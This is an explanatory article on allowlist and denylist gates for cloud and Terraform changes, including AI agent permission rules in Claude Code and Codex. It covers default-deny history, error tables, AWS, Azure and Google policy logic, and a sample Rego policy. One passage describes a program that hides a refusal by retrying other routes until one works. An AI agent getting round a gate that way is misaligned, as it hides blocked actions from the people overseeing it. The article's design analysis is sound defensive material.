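# Allowlists and denylists for gating automated changes and novel actions

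## What are allowlists and denylists?

A system with an allowlist permits only what an organisation has approved, while a system with a denylist permits everything except what the organisation has prohibited. Administrators have long applied such lists to email senders, network addresses and the programs that may run on a computer. They now also apply them to changes in software and cloud systems, where an automatic check allows or blocks each change that a person or an AI agent proposes.

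Suppose a company rents its servers and databases from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and lets an AI agent propose changes to them. Microsoft's *Tutorial* on restricting resource types includes a ready-made rule for each kind of list. An administrator can use "Not allowed resource types" as a denylist of types to refuse, or "Allowed resource types" as an allowlist of types to accept. The company chose one of these rules and wrote its list a year ago, and the agent now proposes a type of database that Microsoft introduced last month. The new type isn't on the list, so Azure creates the database if the list is a denylist and refuses it if the list is an allowlist. The choice of list therefore determines what happens to types that nobody at the company has considered.

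By default, Azure's built-in "allowed" rule covers only resource types that support tags and a location, so a new type without those properties would get past the allowlist too. An administrator can set the rule to cover all types.

### The path of a proposed change

Changes of this sort often begin as text. Under infrastructure as code, engineers describe servers, storage and networks in text files, and a tool such as HashiCorp's Terraform builds what the files describe. To enlarge a database, an engineer edits a line in a file and runs Terraform. Anything that can write text can therefore propose a change. HashiCorp's *Scale infrastructure with new Terraform and Packer features at HashiConf 2025* describes a connector that lets developers create, run and update Terraform workspaces from AI tools.

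Before Terraform changes anything, it produces a plan showing what it will create, alter or delete. Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* shows that each entry in the machine-readable version of the plan gives the resource type and the action, such as "aws_instance" (a server in Amazon's cloud) and "create". Open Policy Agent is an open-source program that evaluates data against rules, so it can check these entries.

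The rules are written as programs, an approach called policy as code, and a machine applies them to every plan or request. Engineers can keep them under version control and test them like any other program. HashiCorp's established framework, Sentinel, runs the rules after Terraform plans a change and before it carries the change out, a step called "apply". In July 2026 HashiCorp opened a public beta of a newer framework, tfpolicy, whose rules use the same language as Terraform's own files. According to InfoQ's *Terraform Introduces tfpolicy, an HCL-based Policy-as-Code Framework* (2026), HashiCorp will keep supporting Sentinel but now prefers tfpolicy.

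The gate is the automatic check that applies these rules and passes, refuses or holds the proposed change. In HashiCorp's *Writing and Testing Sentinel Policies for Terraform*, a plan must satisfy every policy to reach the apply step, unless an authorised person overrides the result. Terraform then sends its requests to the cloud provider, which may run its own check. Azure applies its two rules at this stage. One change can therefore go through several gates in sequence, each with its own lists.

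An allowlist or denylist can block a Terraform change only if the values it checks are known before the change is applied. Some values, such as identifiers that the cloud provider assigns, do not exist until Terraform has built the resource. HashiCorp's *Terraform policy* therefore provides for checks at three points: before Terraform downloads its plug-ins and templates, on the plan, and after the apply step for values missing from the plan. A violation found after the apply step only sends a notice to the team, and a person has to repair the infrastructure by hand.

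### Defaults and errors

Allowlists and denylists differ in how they treat an unlisted change, meaning one that no rule mentions. An allowlist refuses it, which is called default-deny, while a denylist lets it through, which is called default-permit. Google Cloud's *Restrict service usage* describes a rule that can be set as either a denylist, which allows any service the administrator has not denied, or an allowlist, which denies any service the administrator has not allowed, but not both. Access control researchers call a default-deny policy closed and a default-permit policy open.

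Either gate can make a false pass, which lets a harmful change through, or a false block, which refuses a harmless one. In the Azure case, the denylist gate lets the new database type through, which is a false pass if the type is harmful, for example because it exposes customer records to the internet. The allowlist gate refuses the type, which is a false block if the type is harmless. Neither gate has the information needed to tell whether the type is harmful.

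Listed changes can also go wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects several definitions of an allowlist in its glossary, under the older term *whitelist*. One requires listed items to be both approved and known to be benign, while another requires only that they be authorised under a well-defined baseline. The weaker definition fits practice better, because a gate compares names or properties with a list and does not test for harm. If the people who wrote the list approved something dangerous, the gate will pass it every time.

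### When the set of options grows

An allowlist and a denylist can produce the same results as long as no new options appear. CodePath's *Prefer whitelisting over blacklisting*, a guide for programmers, gives an example with six options, A to F, of which a system should accept A, B and C. An allowlist of A, B and C produces the same results for all six as a denylist of D, E and F. If a new option Z appears, it is on neither list, so a system using the denylist accepts it, while one using the allowlist refuses it.

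Let U be the full set of options, Y the allowlist and N the denylist. The point then takes two lines:

Suppose the set U of possible actions is fixed, and the denylist N contains every action in U that is not on the allowlist Y. Then the two gates allow the same actions.

*Larger set:* if z is a new option outside U, then z is in neither Y nor N, and only the default decides.

Someone can always restore the agreement by editing a list, but different people have to act at different times. A denylist gate that allows a dangerous Z stays wrong until somebody notices Z and adds it, while an allowlist gate that blocks a harmless and useful Z stays wrong until somebody asks for Z and gets it approved. The allowlist is right in CodePath's example because CodePath stipulates that Z is dangerous. The example proves that the two gates can reach different verdicts. To justify its preference for default-deny,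 which most security guidance shares, CodePath would also have to assume something about how often new things are harmful and how bad each kind of error is.

A classic access-control model denies all access to new objects by default. *Access Control*, a survey by Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati, describes the model as a table with one row for each user or process and one column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the privileges that user or process has on that object. When a new object o′ is created, the model adds an empty column for it: A′[s, o′] = ∅ for every user or process s, where A′ is the updated table. Nobody, including the creator, can use the object until another operation adds a privilege to that column. The survey's sample command for creating a file therefore includes a second step that makes the creator its owner. Default-deny in this model allows new objects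 to be created but requires someone to specify who may use them.

The default can be hard to find in a working gate. A rule in Open Policy Agent's tutorial sets authorisation to false by default, which looks like default-deny, but it then passes any plan that scores below 30 points and makes no change to access permissions. Creating an auto-scaling group (a pool of servers that grows and shrinks with demand) adds 10 points and deleting one adds 100. Creating a single server adds 1 point and deleting one adds 10. A plan that creates one group and one server scores 11 and passes, while a plan that creates three groups and one server scores 31 and fails.

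But the rule has weights for only those two resource types. The tutorial's plan also creates a launch configuration, a template for new servers, which adds nothing to the 11 points. A plan containing only unweighted types, such as one that creates a hundred databases, would score zero and pass. The opening line sets the default to "false", but that default applies only when the conditions fail, and an unlisted type cannot make them fail. The gate therefore permits unlisted types by default. This is only a teaching example, but it is a good reason to test a gate's default by sending it something unlisted.

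### Three ways to be unforeseen

The letter Z stands for a new kind of thing, like the database type in the Azure case. A change can also be unforeseen because a familiar thing has a new field or a new value. HashiCorp's *resource_policy*, the reference page for one type of tfpolicy rule, has an example of each list for values. One rule requires every server in a testing environment to be size "t3.micro". This is an allowlist with one entry, so it would refuse any new size Amazon introduced. Another rule forbids the access settings "public-read" and "public-read-write" on a storage bucket. This is a denylist with two entries, and it would allow a third setting that also made the bucket public.

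New fields are harder to handle than new values. Both of these rules apply to a named type of resource and check only the fields they name. If Amazon adds a field to its servers next year, the "t3.micro" rule will not check it, even though the rule is strict about size. A company may keep a short allowlist of resource types and still permit every future option on those types without having decided to. So "we use an allowlist" is an incomplete description of a gate unless it also specifies what kind of thing is on the list.

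An unforeseen value also need not be new. An early Sentinel example from HashiCorp is meant to block firewall settings that admit traffic from the whole internet. It looks for the address range 0.0.0.0/0, which covers every IPv4 address. The ranges 0.0.0.0/1 and 128.0.0.0/1 each cover half of those addresses, so a setting that listed both would admit the same traffic. The rule would pass that setting because neither range equals 0.0.0.0/0. Both notations are much older than the rule, but they count as unforeseen because the list's author did not think of them.

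A rule that examines resources one at a time cannot catch a new combination of familiar resources and values whose joint effect is unfamiliar. HashiCorp's *Introducing tfpolicy* accordingly presents rules about relationships between resources as a main addition.

### Gates that hold both lists

Most gates in use hold both kinds of rule. HashiCorp's collection of sample policies has one called "Allowed providers" and another called "Prohibited providers" (a provider is the plug-in through which Terraform connects to a particular cloud). If a change matches neither list, the default applies. If it matches both, the gate needs a rule for which list takes precedence.

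When a request matches both a permission and a prohibition, the prohibition usually wins. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon's cloud business AWS, follows this rule. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* gives the example of a photo-sharing service where Jane lets her friends view an album. The service forbids anyone to act on another person's photo if it is tagged "private". Jane has mistakenly put a photo of a receipt with that tag in the album. When her friend Alice tries to view it, Cedar refuses the request because the service's prohibition overrides Jane's permission. AWS has used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar denies requests by default, that a prohibition overrides any permission, and that the order of the rules never affects the decision.

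The last property, that prohibitions win regardless of order, is less common than it may sound. Firewalls typically act on the first rule that matches, so swapping two rules can reverse the result, and whoever adds a rule has to know every rule above it. Where prohibitions always win, a new permission can never cancel an existing prohibition.

That also explains why a default-deny gate would include a denylist, which might seem unnecessary there. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* gives a short policy for its access-management service, IAM. The policy allows every action whose name begins with "Get" or "List" and denies every action whose name ends with "Report".

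| Requested action | On the allowlist? | On the denylist? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GetUser | yes | no | pass |
| GetOrganizationsAccessReport | yes | yes | refuse (explicit deny) |
| CreatePolicy | no | no | refuse (implicit deny) |
| GenerateCredentialReport | no | yes | refuse (explicit deny) |

Today the gate would refuse GenerateCredentialReport even without the denylist, since nothing allows it. The denylist would still block it if a colleague later added a policy allowing it, whereas an implicit denial, such as the one for CreatePolicy, ends as soon as somebody allows the action. A list can also cover actions that do not exist yet. If AWS adds an action next year whose name begins with "Get", this allowlist will already approve it, unless the name ends in "Report".

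When deny rules override allow rules, exceptions are harder to write. In Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, a rule that denies every command beginning with "aws" also blocks "aws s3 ls", which only lists stored files, even if another rule allows that exact command. To make the exception, someone has to narrow the deny rule.

Claude Code's rules also have a verdict between allow and deny, which makes the agent stop and ask a person. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and acts on the first match. Codex, OpenAI's corresponding agent, ranks its verdicts in the same order of strictness, and OpenAI's *Rules* states that the most restrictive match wins. A gate on infrastructure can also hold a change for review, and it can do so by default, so that an unlisted change waits until a person has reviewed it.

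## Why refuse by default?

Engineers have argued for default-deny since the 1960s. The best-known argument comes from Multics, an operating system designed in that decade to let many people share one computer. *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) lists five principles the project arrived at while building the system, the first of which was to base protection on permission rather than exclusion. Every file had an access control list specifying who could read, change or run it. When a program tried to open a file, Multics looked on the list for the name of the person responsible for the program and refused access if it found no match.

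A year later, Saltzer and Michael Schroeder repeated the argument almost word for word in a tutorial on computer protection and named the principle "fail-safe defaults". Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, was still teaching from a copy of the tutorial's page on the principle four decades later.

Saltzer's 1974 paper credits nobody for the idea, but the 1975 tutorial credits E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. A footnote adds that many such ideas had spread by word of mouth or in internal memos, and that the tutorial credits ideas from other fields to whoever first saw their use in computer protection. Glaser may therefore have been the first to apply the principle to computers without having invented it.

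The argument takes only a few sentences, but it contains four claims that can be true or false separately:

- Designers should need reasons for granting access, not reasons for withholding it.
- In a large system people will give some objects too little thought, and refusing access to those is safer.
- A mistake in a rule that permits tends to refuse, while a mistake in a rule that prohibits tends to admit.
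- People detect a wrongful refusal quickly, but may never notice a wrongful admission in normal use.

### Who has to give reasons

Under default-deny, whoever wants access has to explain why, and they usually can. An engineer who asks for a new type of database, for example, tends to know what it is for. Under default-permit, someone else has to think of a reason to block the database before anyone creates one.

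Refusing by default works only if it is easy to ask for approval. Saltzer warned that a single administrator who has to make too many decisions becomes a bottleneck, and that users then get used to bypassing the administrator, which may weaken protection. Multics therefore let users control access to their own files. Similarly, if a company takes two weeks to approve a new resource type, its engineers may put data into an approved service that was never meant to hold it.

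### Forgotten objects and mistaken rules

People do overlook things in large systems, and the company in the Azure example could not have considered a database type that did not yet exist. But even Multics did not shut everyone out of a file whose owner gave no thought to access. To save users effort, it gave each new file a copy of an initial access list kept in the surrounding directory. If that list let a whole project read and write, the project could read and write the overlooked file too, and default-deny protected the file only from people the list left out.

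The claim about mistakes is true of omissions and slips. If the owner of a file means to admit Jones but types "Jnoes", Jones can't get in and will report the problem. If the owner makes the same slip in a prohibition meant to exclude Jones, Jones gets in. But a permission that is too broad lets in people the owner didn't mean to admit. Multics used an asterisk for "anyone", so an owner who wrote `*.Inventory.*` instead of `Jones.Inventory.*` would admit everybody on the Inventory project.

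| Mistake in the list | Effect in an allowlist | Effect in a denylist |
|---|---|---|
| An entry is missing or too narrow | false block | false pass |
| An entry is too broad | false pass | false block |

Saltzer's claim therefore also depends on people leaving entries out more often than they write them too broadly. That seems plausible when someone is writing a list from scratch, but much less so when they are correcting one after a complaint.

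*How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) examined cases from online forums and mailing lists in which systems had denied access to legitimate users. According to Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023), in *Multiview*, the fix introduced a security misconfiguration in 38.1% of them. For one problem with the Apache web server, the top-voted answer was to turn off its access control completely. People who ask strangers for help are probably more stuck than most, so the rate among all administrators could be lower. But Shen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 11 professionals and 9 graduate students worked on five real cases. Without the researchers' diagnostic tool, 44.0% of the fixes were insecure, compared with 2.0% when participants used it.

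In one of their examples, Alice, a volunteer, needs the server's folder of application files for 2021, but only staff can open it. The administrator could write a rule that admits her to that one folder, but it is easier to give her access to the folders for every year or add her to the staff group. Any of these fixes ends the complaint, and then nobody has a reason to look at the rule again. So an allowlist's false block, supposedly the safe kind of error, can lead within an hour to a false pass that lasts for years.

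### Who notices a refusal?

Saltzer and Schroeder explain that wrongful admissions stay hidden because people seldom try to reach things they shouldn't, so a rule that admits too much causes no trouble in normal use. Shen and colleagues likewise observe that users report denials but rarely notice or complain about excess permissions. This half of the claim about detection has held up well.

The other half, that people detect refusals quickly, is less well supported. Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023), in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, examined every point they could find where five widely used server programs deny access. With default settings, the share of these points that logged nothing ranged from 14.1% in Vsftpd, a file-transfer server, to 64.7% in NFS-Ganesha, a server for shared files. Many of the log messages were little help. Apache, for example, recorded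 the same generic code whether it refused a request because of the request's method, the sender's address or a server setting.

A user who can't open a page knows that something is wrong, but the administrator may not know which rule to change and start guessing. In one study, 32 administrators worked on six real cases, some with the original log messages and some with improved ones. They made 27 insecure fixes with the original messages and one with the improved messages, which also cut diagnosis time by 64.2% on average. The security of a gate that refuses by default therefore depends partly on its error messages.

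All of this assumes that a person made the request. In Multics, the process that made backup copies was subject to the same lists as any user. An owner who left it off a file's list could have kept using the file and learned of the refusal only after losing the file. Multics usually put the backup process on the initial list, which made that mistake less likely. A modern program can make a refusal even harder to notice by catching the error and trying other routes until one works. Nobody complains because the task gets done, and the refusal goes unnoticed unless the gate reports it to someone who reads the reports.

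### Counting the good and the bad

Marcus Ranum's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) lists "default permit" first and "enumerating badness", the practice of listing everything harmful, second. Early network managers had blocked three risky services and let all other traffic through, so each time somebody found a hole in a fourth service, they had to respond before attackers exploited it. By 2005 a typical antivirus package recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and some analysts estimated that 200 to 700 new threats appeared every month. Ranum's own computer had about 30 legitimate programs. It seemed absurd to him to track 75,000 viruses when he could list those 30 programs and block everything else.

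The argument compares the harmful programs in the whole world with the useful programs on one machine. A reader raised this objection in a comment on *Whitelisting vs. Blacklisting*, a later essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier. The reader added that, according to counts by companies that compile allowlists, legitimate programs worldwide outnumber malicious ones by orders of magnitude.

Ranum's comparison is still a fair measure of how long each list must be. A denylist has to cover every harmful program that might arrive from anywhere, while an allowlist has to cover only the programs this machine needs. But the comparison is little help in judging whether a given unlisted program is harmful. That depends on what share of the unlisted programs people try to run on this machine are harmful, and neither worldwide total gives that share.

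The argument that an allowlist is shorter than a denylist holds only where the needed set is small, changes slowly and is known to whoever writes the list. Ranum's best example meets all three conditions. For an online banking project, Ranum persuaded the client to list every correctly structured web address on its site and send all other requests to a locked-down server. The bank could list the addresses because it had created them. When executives objected that nobody could know every program on a complicated corporate network, Ranum replied that a technology chief who didn't know what the technology was doing couldn't plan its capacity or security either. That is a good reason to make an inventory, but the inventory may still be long.

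In Silicon UK's *Whitelisting is good for ATMs, not so good for humans*, Carey Nachenberg, an engineer at the antivirus company Symantec, accepted that an allowlist is fairly easy to build for a locked-down server. But Nachenberg thought a comprehensive one was all but impossible for most companies, because users install millions of legitimate programs every day from hundreds of thousands of vendors. Symantec sold denylists, so it stood to gain from this argument. The figures are also worldwide, so they matter much less to a company that lists only the programs it uses than to a security firm that keeps one list for all its customers.

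Schneier's rule of thumb is to choose between an allowlist and a denylist by how many people a place admits. An office gives keys to the few people it admits, while a casino, which admits almost everyone, keeps a list of those it has banned. Saltzer had already met the casino's problem in Multics, where a file's owner could admit a whole project and add an entry that shut out one member, Smith. He acknowledges in a footnote that this breaks the principle of preferring permission to exclusion, and explains that the alternative was to list every other member of the project. The drawback is that anyone who joins the project later can use the file without its owner having decided to allow it.

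For changes to cloud systems, the size argument can work well for an allowlist of resource types. A company typically needs only a fraction of the types its provider offers, so the list can be as manageable as Ranum's 30 programs. But such a list leaves the settings unchecked, and a storage bucket can be harmless or disastrous depending on who can read it. A denylist can also be short, because a single rule against public access to storage can cover countless dangerous plans, provided that it checks who can actually read the data.

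### Safe for what?

Saltzer and Schroeder call a refusal "a safe situation", and for secrecy it usually is, since nobody has read the file. Refusing a proposed change leaves the system as it was, so the refusal is only as safe as the system's present state. Suppose an online shop's database runs out of disk space, and the engineer on duty proposes to move it to a larger type of storage that is not on the allowlist. The gate refuses. The engineer sees this at once, as Saltzer predicted, but the shop stays closed. Bauer, Garriss and Reiter (2011) also point out, in *Detecting and resolving policy misconfigurations in access-control systems*, that wrongly denying access to information wastes time and can have very severe consequences in fields such as health care.

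A "safe" failure can mean one that preserves security or one that keeps a service running, and these goals can conflict. myctrl.tools' *Secure Failure And Recovery*, a copy of an official US security control, requires that neither a failure nor the recovery from it violate security policy. Google's guidance on resilient systems calls for services that ideally keep running throughout an incident, perhaps in a reduced form. The gate that blocked the database repair meets the security requirement but works against Google's aim. Designers of electric door locks also have to choose whether a lock opens in a power cut to let people escape or stays shut to keep thieves out.

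A gate that has broken or lacks the information it needs can either allow changes ("fail open") or refuse them ("fail closed"). This choice is separate from the gate's default for unlisted changes. The Coder Cafe describes a Google service that approves disruptive actions, such as rebooting a machine, and rejects requests when it loses information critical to the decision. The Coder Cafe presents this as putting control ahead of availability, but refusing a reboot also keeps the machine running. Whether a refusal helps or hurts a service depends on whether the change would have interrupted or restored it.

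Saltzer saw that a strict system needs a way in for emergencies. If the only manager with access to a vital database is in hospital, someone has to let another manager in. Saltzer proposed a "locksmith", an administrator authorised to do this and required to leave a record. Otherwise the organisation would send a programmer into the computer room to alter the system directly, perhaps with no record at all. Saltzer also worried that the locksmith's hidden way in would invite misuse. People have to improvise when there is no planned route. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) opens with a day in 2012 when a company-wide announcement at Google set off a chain of failures in its internal password manager, and staff eventually needed a power drill to get it working again.

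### A yardstick for graceful failure

"Safe" is thus too coarse a word for comparing gates, because either list will sometimes be wrong and a refusal can do more damage than an admission. It is more useful to ask how gracefully a gate fails. A graceful failure is one that people notice soon, that does limited and reversible harm, that lets other work continue and that is cheap to correct. This gives five things to check after any false pass or false block:

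- **Visibility:** how long does it take for someone who can fix the error to learn of it? A line in a log that nobody reads does not count.
- **Size of harm:** how much damage does the error do before somebody stops it? Blocking a test server may cost an afternoon, while blocking the database repair costs a night's sales.
- **Reversibility:** can anyone undo the damage? An engineer can delete an unwanted server or resubmit a refused change, but cannot recall customer records that strangers have copied.
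- **Other work:** does the error affect one change, or does it also hold up unrelated changes and running services?
- **Cost of correcting the rule:** how much time and knowledge does a correct fix take, and how likely is the fix to open a new hole, as it did for Alice?

These measures interact. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss a suggestion that a reliable record of each breach could sometimes replace stronger protection. An army that knows the enemy has its battle plan, for example, can draw up another, so visibility makes up for weak prevention, but only because the plan is replaceable. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the method rarely suited computers, since a clever attacker can erase the record. A colleague who makes an honest mistake has no reason to erase it, so a false pass can be much more graceful after an accident than after an attack.

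A false block can also be the worse error even when it scores well on most of the list. The engineer with the full database knows about the refusal immediately, and adding one storage type to the allowlist may take a minute. But if the only person allowed to add it is asleep, the shop stays closed until morning.

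## How do cloud and pipeline tools write each kind of rule?

Cloud providers let a company set central rules for all its accounts, which apply whether a person or a tool makes the change. AWS calls these rules service control policies (SCPs). A company arranges its AWS accounts in a tree, with a root at the top and organisational units below it, and attaches SCPs to the root, a unit or a single account.

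AWS's *Get more out of service control policies in a multi-account environment* explains that an SCP limits what an account can do but grants no permissions, so a user also needs a permission within the account. SCPs don't affect the organisation's management account, which is one reason AWS gives for not running applications there.

### How AWS evaluates a request

When someone in an account requests an action, AWS looks at every level on the path from the root down to that account. AWS's *SCP evaluation* sets out the logic, which comes to three steps:

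1. If an SCP at any level denies the action, AWS refuses it (an explicit deny).
2. If no SCP denies the action, AWS checks that at least one SCP at every level allows it. If a level has no such SCP, AWS refuses the action (an implicit deny).
3. If every level allows the action, AWS goes on to the permissions within the account.

Let A₁ to Aₙ be the sets of actions that the SCPs at each level allow, and let D be the set of actions that an SCP at any level denies. The SCPs then permit

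(A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ) ∖ D.

Suppose the root allows everything but denies S3, AWS's storage service, while a unit for testing allows only S3. An account in that unit can't use any service. The root's explicit deny blocks S3, and an implicit deny blocks everything else because the unit doesn't allow it.

On this logic, a company that switched on SCPs without writing any would stop all its accounts from working. To prevent this, AWS attaches an SCP called FullAWSAccess to the root and to every unit and account. Its one statement allows every action on every resource. This gives a new customer a default-permit gate, even though the evaluation logic is default-deny. Each set A contains everything, including actions in services that AWS has yet to launch, so only D makes any difference.

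An administrator creates an allowlist by replacing FullAWSAccess with an SCP that names the approved services. AWS's example allows EC2 (rented servers), CloudWatch (monitoring) and the service that manages the organisation. Replacing FullAWSAccess at the root is enough, because an action must be allowed at every level. Accounts can't use a new AWS service until somebody adds it to the list. But the example approves EC2 with the pattern `ec2:*`, which also matches any action that AWS adds to EC2 later.

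AWS's *Identity Guide* tells administrators to attach the new allowlist before removing FullAWSAccess, since changes take effect immediately and removing it first would block everything. The allowlist has to include every service already in use. AWS records which services each account last used, which helps in drawing up the list.

### Prohibitions that work as allowlists

An administrator can also write an allowlist as a prohibition:

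```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "NotAction": ["ec2:*", "s3:*", "cloudwatch:*"],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

`NotAction` matches every action except the ones listed, so this statement denies everything outside the three services, including any service AWS launches later. As AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* points out, it doesn't grant access to the three services, so another statement still has to allow them. If the deny statement is in an SCP, FullAWSAccess can allow them and can stay attached.

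The word "Allow" or "Deny" therefore doesn't reveal which kind of list a statement contains:

| Statement | Effect on an unlisted action | Kind of list |
|---|---|---|
| Allow with `Action` | does not allow it | allowlist |
| Allow with `NotAction` | allows it | denylist |
| Deny with `Action` | does not deny it | denylist |
| Deny with `NotAction` | denies it | allowlist |

The names people give these rules are also unreliable. A Salesforce tool generates a "Deny with `NotAction`" policy and labels it "AllowList", while AWS describes a rule of the same form as a deny list.

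AWS's rule is an allowlist that restricts a company to two European Regions, which are areas where AWS has data centres. It denies every action outside those Regions, except actions in a list of mostly global services. The rule would therefore block most activity in any new Region AWS opens, but it wouldn't restrict new services launched in the two approved Regions.

AWS's *Unlock new possibilities* gives a similar rule for Bedrock, its service for running AI models. An older policy denied models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and Meta, so it allowed models from any other developer. The replacement uses `NotResource`, the equivalent of `NotAction` for resources, to deny all models except Amazon's own, so it blocks a new developer's models without any edit. This makes the rule an allowlist of models, but it is still a denylist of actions because it denies three named actions and allows every other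 Bedrock action. If AWS added another action for running a model, people could use it with any developer's model.

### Why AWS recommends explicit denies

AWS recommends explicit denies "in most cases", mainly because overlapping permissions can allow more than intended, while each deny works independently of the others.

Suppose the security team attaches an SCP to the root that allows X = {EC2, S3}, and removes FullAWSAccess there. The team wants accounts to use nothing else. A colleague later attaches a second SCP to the root, also meant as a restriction, that allows Y = {S3, RDS}, where RDS is a database service. AWS needs only one SCP at each level to allow an action, so the accounts can now use

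X ∪ Y = {EC2, S3, RDS}.

The security team's list no longer keeps RDS out, although nobody has edited it. If both lists had been "deny everything except" rules, the accounts could have used only

X ∩ Y = {S3}.

That might also be a mistake, because it would block people who need EC2, but they would soon complain. Adding an allow never shrinks the set of permitted actions, and adding a deny never enlarges it. A reviewer can therefore confirm that nobody can delete a storage bucket by reading one denial. With allows alone, the reviewer would have to read every SCP on at least one level to confirm that none of them permits deletion.

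The problem arises only between allows attached at the same level. If the colleague had instead replaced FullAWSAccess with Y on a unit below the root, accounts in that unit would have been limited to S3.

This is a good argument for writing rules as denials, but it doesn't favour denylists over allowlists, because a "deny everything except" rule is just as binding as a denial of one action and also refuses unlisted actions. The argument for denylists is that they need less maintenance. According to AWS's security guidance, nobody has to update a denial when AWS adds a service.

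Under a denylist, a new service is open to every account from the day it launches, whether or not anyone at the company has heard of it. AWS says that under the old Bedrock policy, administrators had to keep adding new models to the denylist to avoid exposure to ones they might not want. A denylist therefore needs little upkeep only if the company is content to accept new services. An allowlist also needs upkeep, since someone must approve each new service that people need.

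Technical limits that have since eased also explain part of the preference for denials. Until AWS (2025) extended the policy language, an Allow statement in an SCP could not carry conditions or name individual resources, so a rule such as "only in these Regions" had to be a denial. SCPs also had tighter size limits, and denials usually take fewer characters. AWS (2026) doubled the maximum size of an SCP to 10,240 characters and raised the number that an administrator can attach at each point in the tree from five to ten.

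A tight limit also encourages wildcards, which approve future actions when used in an allowlist, as the first section showed. A wildcard in a denial, such as `securityhub:Disable*`, blocks future actions instead, which is probably the desired effect.

AWS's security guidance suggests that most companies use both lists, with an allowlist of services at the root and denials for particular actions. This seems sensible, since the allowlist blocks new services until they are approved and the denials protect against known dangers within approved ones.

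### Google Cloud and Azure

An administrator can set Google Cloud's service restriction as either a denylist or an allowlist. Google's example denies Filestore, BigQuery and Cloud Storage. An allowlist of the same three services would block nearly all others.

The rule does not work on certain services that other products depend on, including those for permissions, logging and monitoring, so an administrator who forgets to list the logging service can't accidentally switch off the company's logs. Dependencies can also make the rule stricter than it looks. Google Kubernetes Engine, which runs applications in containers, depends on Google's virtual machines, so restricting the virtual machines also restricts Kubernetes Engine, even if the company has approved it by name.

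Google's rule also controls access to existing resources, and updates take effect immediately, so an incomplete allowlist could interrupt a running application. Azure's deny rules block requests to create or change a resource, but only mark existing resources that break the rule as non-compliant. A similar mistake in Azure would therefore normally leave the application running, but a dangerous resource would also stay in place.

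In Azure, an allowlist is a denial with a "not" in its condition. An adaptation of the example in Microsoft's *Azure Policy definition structure basics* would approve a single resource type like this:

```json
"if": {
  "not": { "field": "type", "in": ["Microsoft.Storage/storageAccounts"] }
},
"then": { "effect": "deny" }
```

Azure's "Not allowed resource types" rule needs no "not": it denies a resource if its type is on the list.

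As the first section noted, Azure's built-in allowlist skips resource types that lack tags and a location, which Azure calls "indexed" mode. This mode checks route tables, which direct network traffic, but not the individual routes in them. Even if an allowlist omits routes, somebody could still add one to an existing table and redirect the traffic. Microsoft recommends "all" mode for most rules, but the setting is easy to miss. If an administrator leaves the mode out of a definition, the allowlist's coverage depends on the tool that uploads it. Azure PowerShell sets the mode to "all", while Azure's other command-line tool leaves it empty, which has the same effect as "indexed".

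Azure applies each rule separately, so one allowlist can't permit what another blocks. Microsoft's *Azure Policy definitions effect basics* gives an example in which one rule permits only the western US and another, on a smaller group of resources within the same subscription, permits only the eastern US. If both rules are set to deny violations, nobody can create anything in that group.

Google does it differently. According to Google Cloud's rules for its resource hierarchy, a project's policy replaces the one above it unless the administrator chooses to merge them. If they merge, the project gets the values that either policy allows, minus any that either denies. The three providers can therefore draw different conclusions from the same pair of lists. Suppose a company approves services P and Q for the whole organisation, and Q and R for one project or account:

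| Provider and setting | Services the project or account can use |
|---|---|
| AWS, with an Allow list at each level | Q |
| Azure, with two "allowed" rules | Q |
| Google Cloud, merging the lists | P, Q, R |
| Google Cloud, replacing the upper list | Q, R |

Under Google Cloud's merge setting, a project can allow a value that the organisation's allowlist omits. An engineer used to AWS, where the organisation's allowlist is a ceiling, might not expect this. The company can block the value with an explicit denial that applies to the project, but a denial set above the project has no effect there if the project's policy replaces the organisation's.

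### Rules for a Terraform plan

The providers' rules act when a request reaches the cloud. A gate on the plan can act earlier and can also check where a resource came from. Engineers often build infrastructure from modules, which are reusable templates with parameters. The plan records whether a storage bucket came from a reviewed module or from code an engineer just wrote, but the request to the cloud provider doesn't include this information.

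HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, can run rules written in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent. HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform* explains that a rule must return a list of violations and that the plan passes if the list is empty. The gate therefore permits changes by default, and an allowlist has to be written as a rule that returns a violation for anything not approved.

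The following policy has three such rules, for a company called Acme:

```rego
package gate

import input.plan as plan

approved_types := {"aws_s3_bucket", "aws_s3_bucket_acl", "aws_sqs_queue"}

module_only := {"aws_s3_bucket", "aws_s3_bucket_acl"}

approved_modules := {["app.terraform.io/acme/bucket/aws", "2.3.0"]}

# Resources that the plan would create or alter
changes contains r if {
    some r in plan.resource_changes
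    r.mode == "managed"
    not r.change.actions in {["no-op"], ["delete"]}
}

# Approved resource types
deny contains msg if {
    some r in changes
    not r.type in approved_types
    msg := sprintf("%s: type not approved", [r.address])
}

# Approved module sources and versions
deny contains msg if {
    some name, call in plan.configuration.root_module.module_calls
    source := object.get(call, "source", "")
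    version := object.get(call, "version_constraint", "")
    not [source, version] in approved_modules
    msg := sprintf("module %s: source or version not approved", [name])
}

# Sensitive types only inside a module
deny contains msg if {
    some r in changes
    r.type in module_only
    not r.module_address
    msg := sprintf("%s: use an approved module", [r.address])
}
```

The rule on types rejects anything outside `approved_types`. Without the word `not`, and with a set of prohibited types instead, it would be a denylist. The rule ignores resources that the plan doesn't change, so an old database of an unapproved type won't block unrelated work. It also ignores deletions, so engineers can remove that database, but the company needs a separate rule to protect the databases it wants to keep.

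The rule on modules requires both the source and the exact version to be on the list. It checks only the modules that an engineer's own files call, so approving a module also approves any modules nested inside it.

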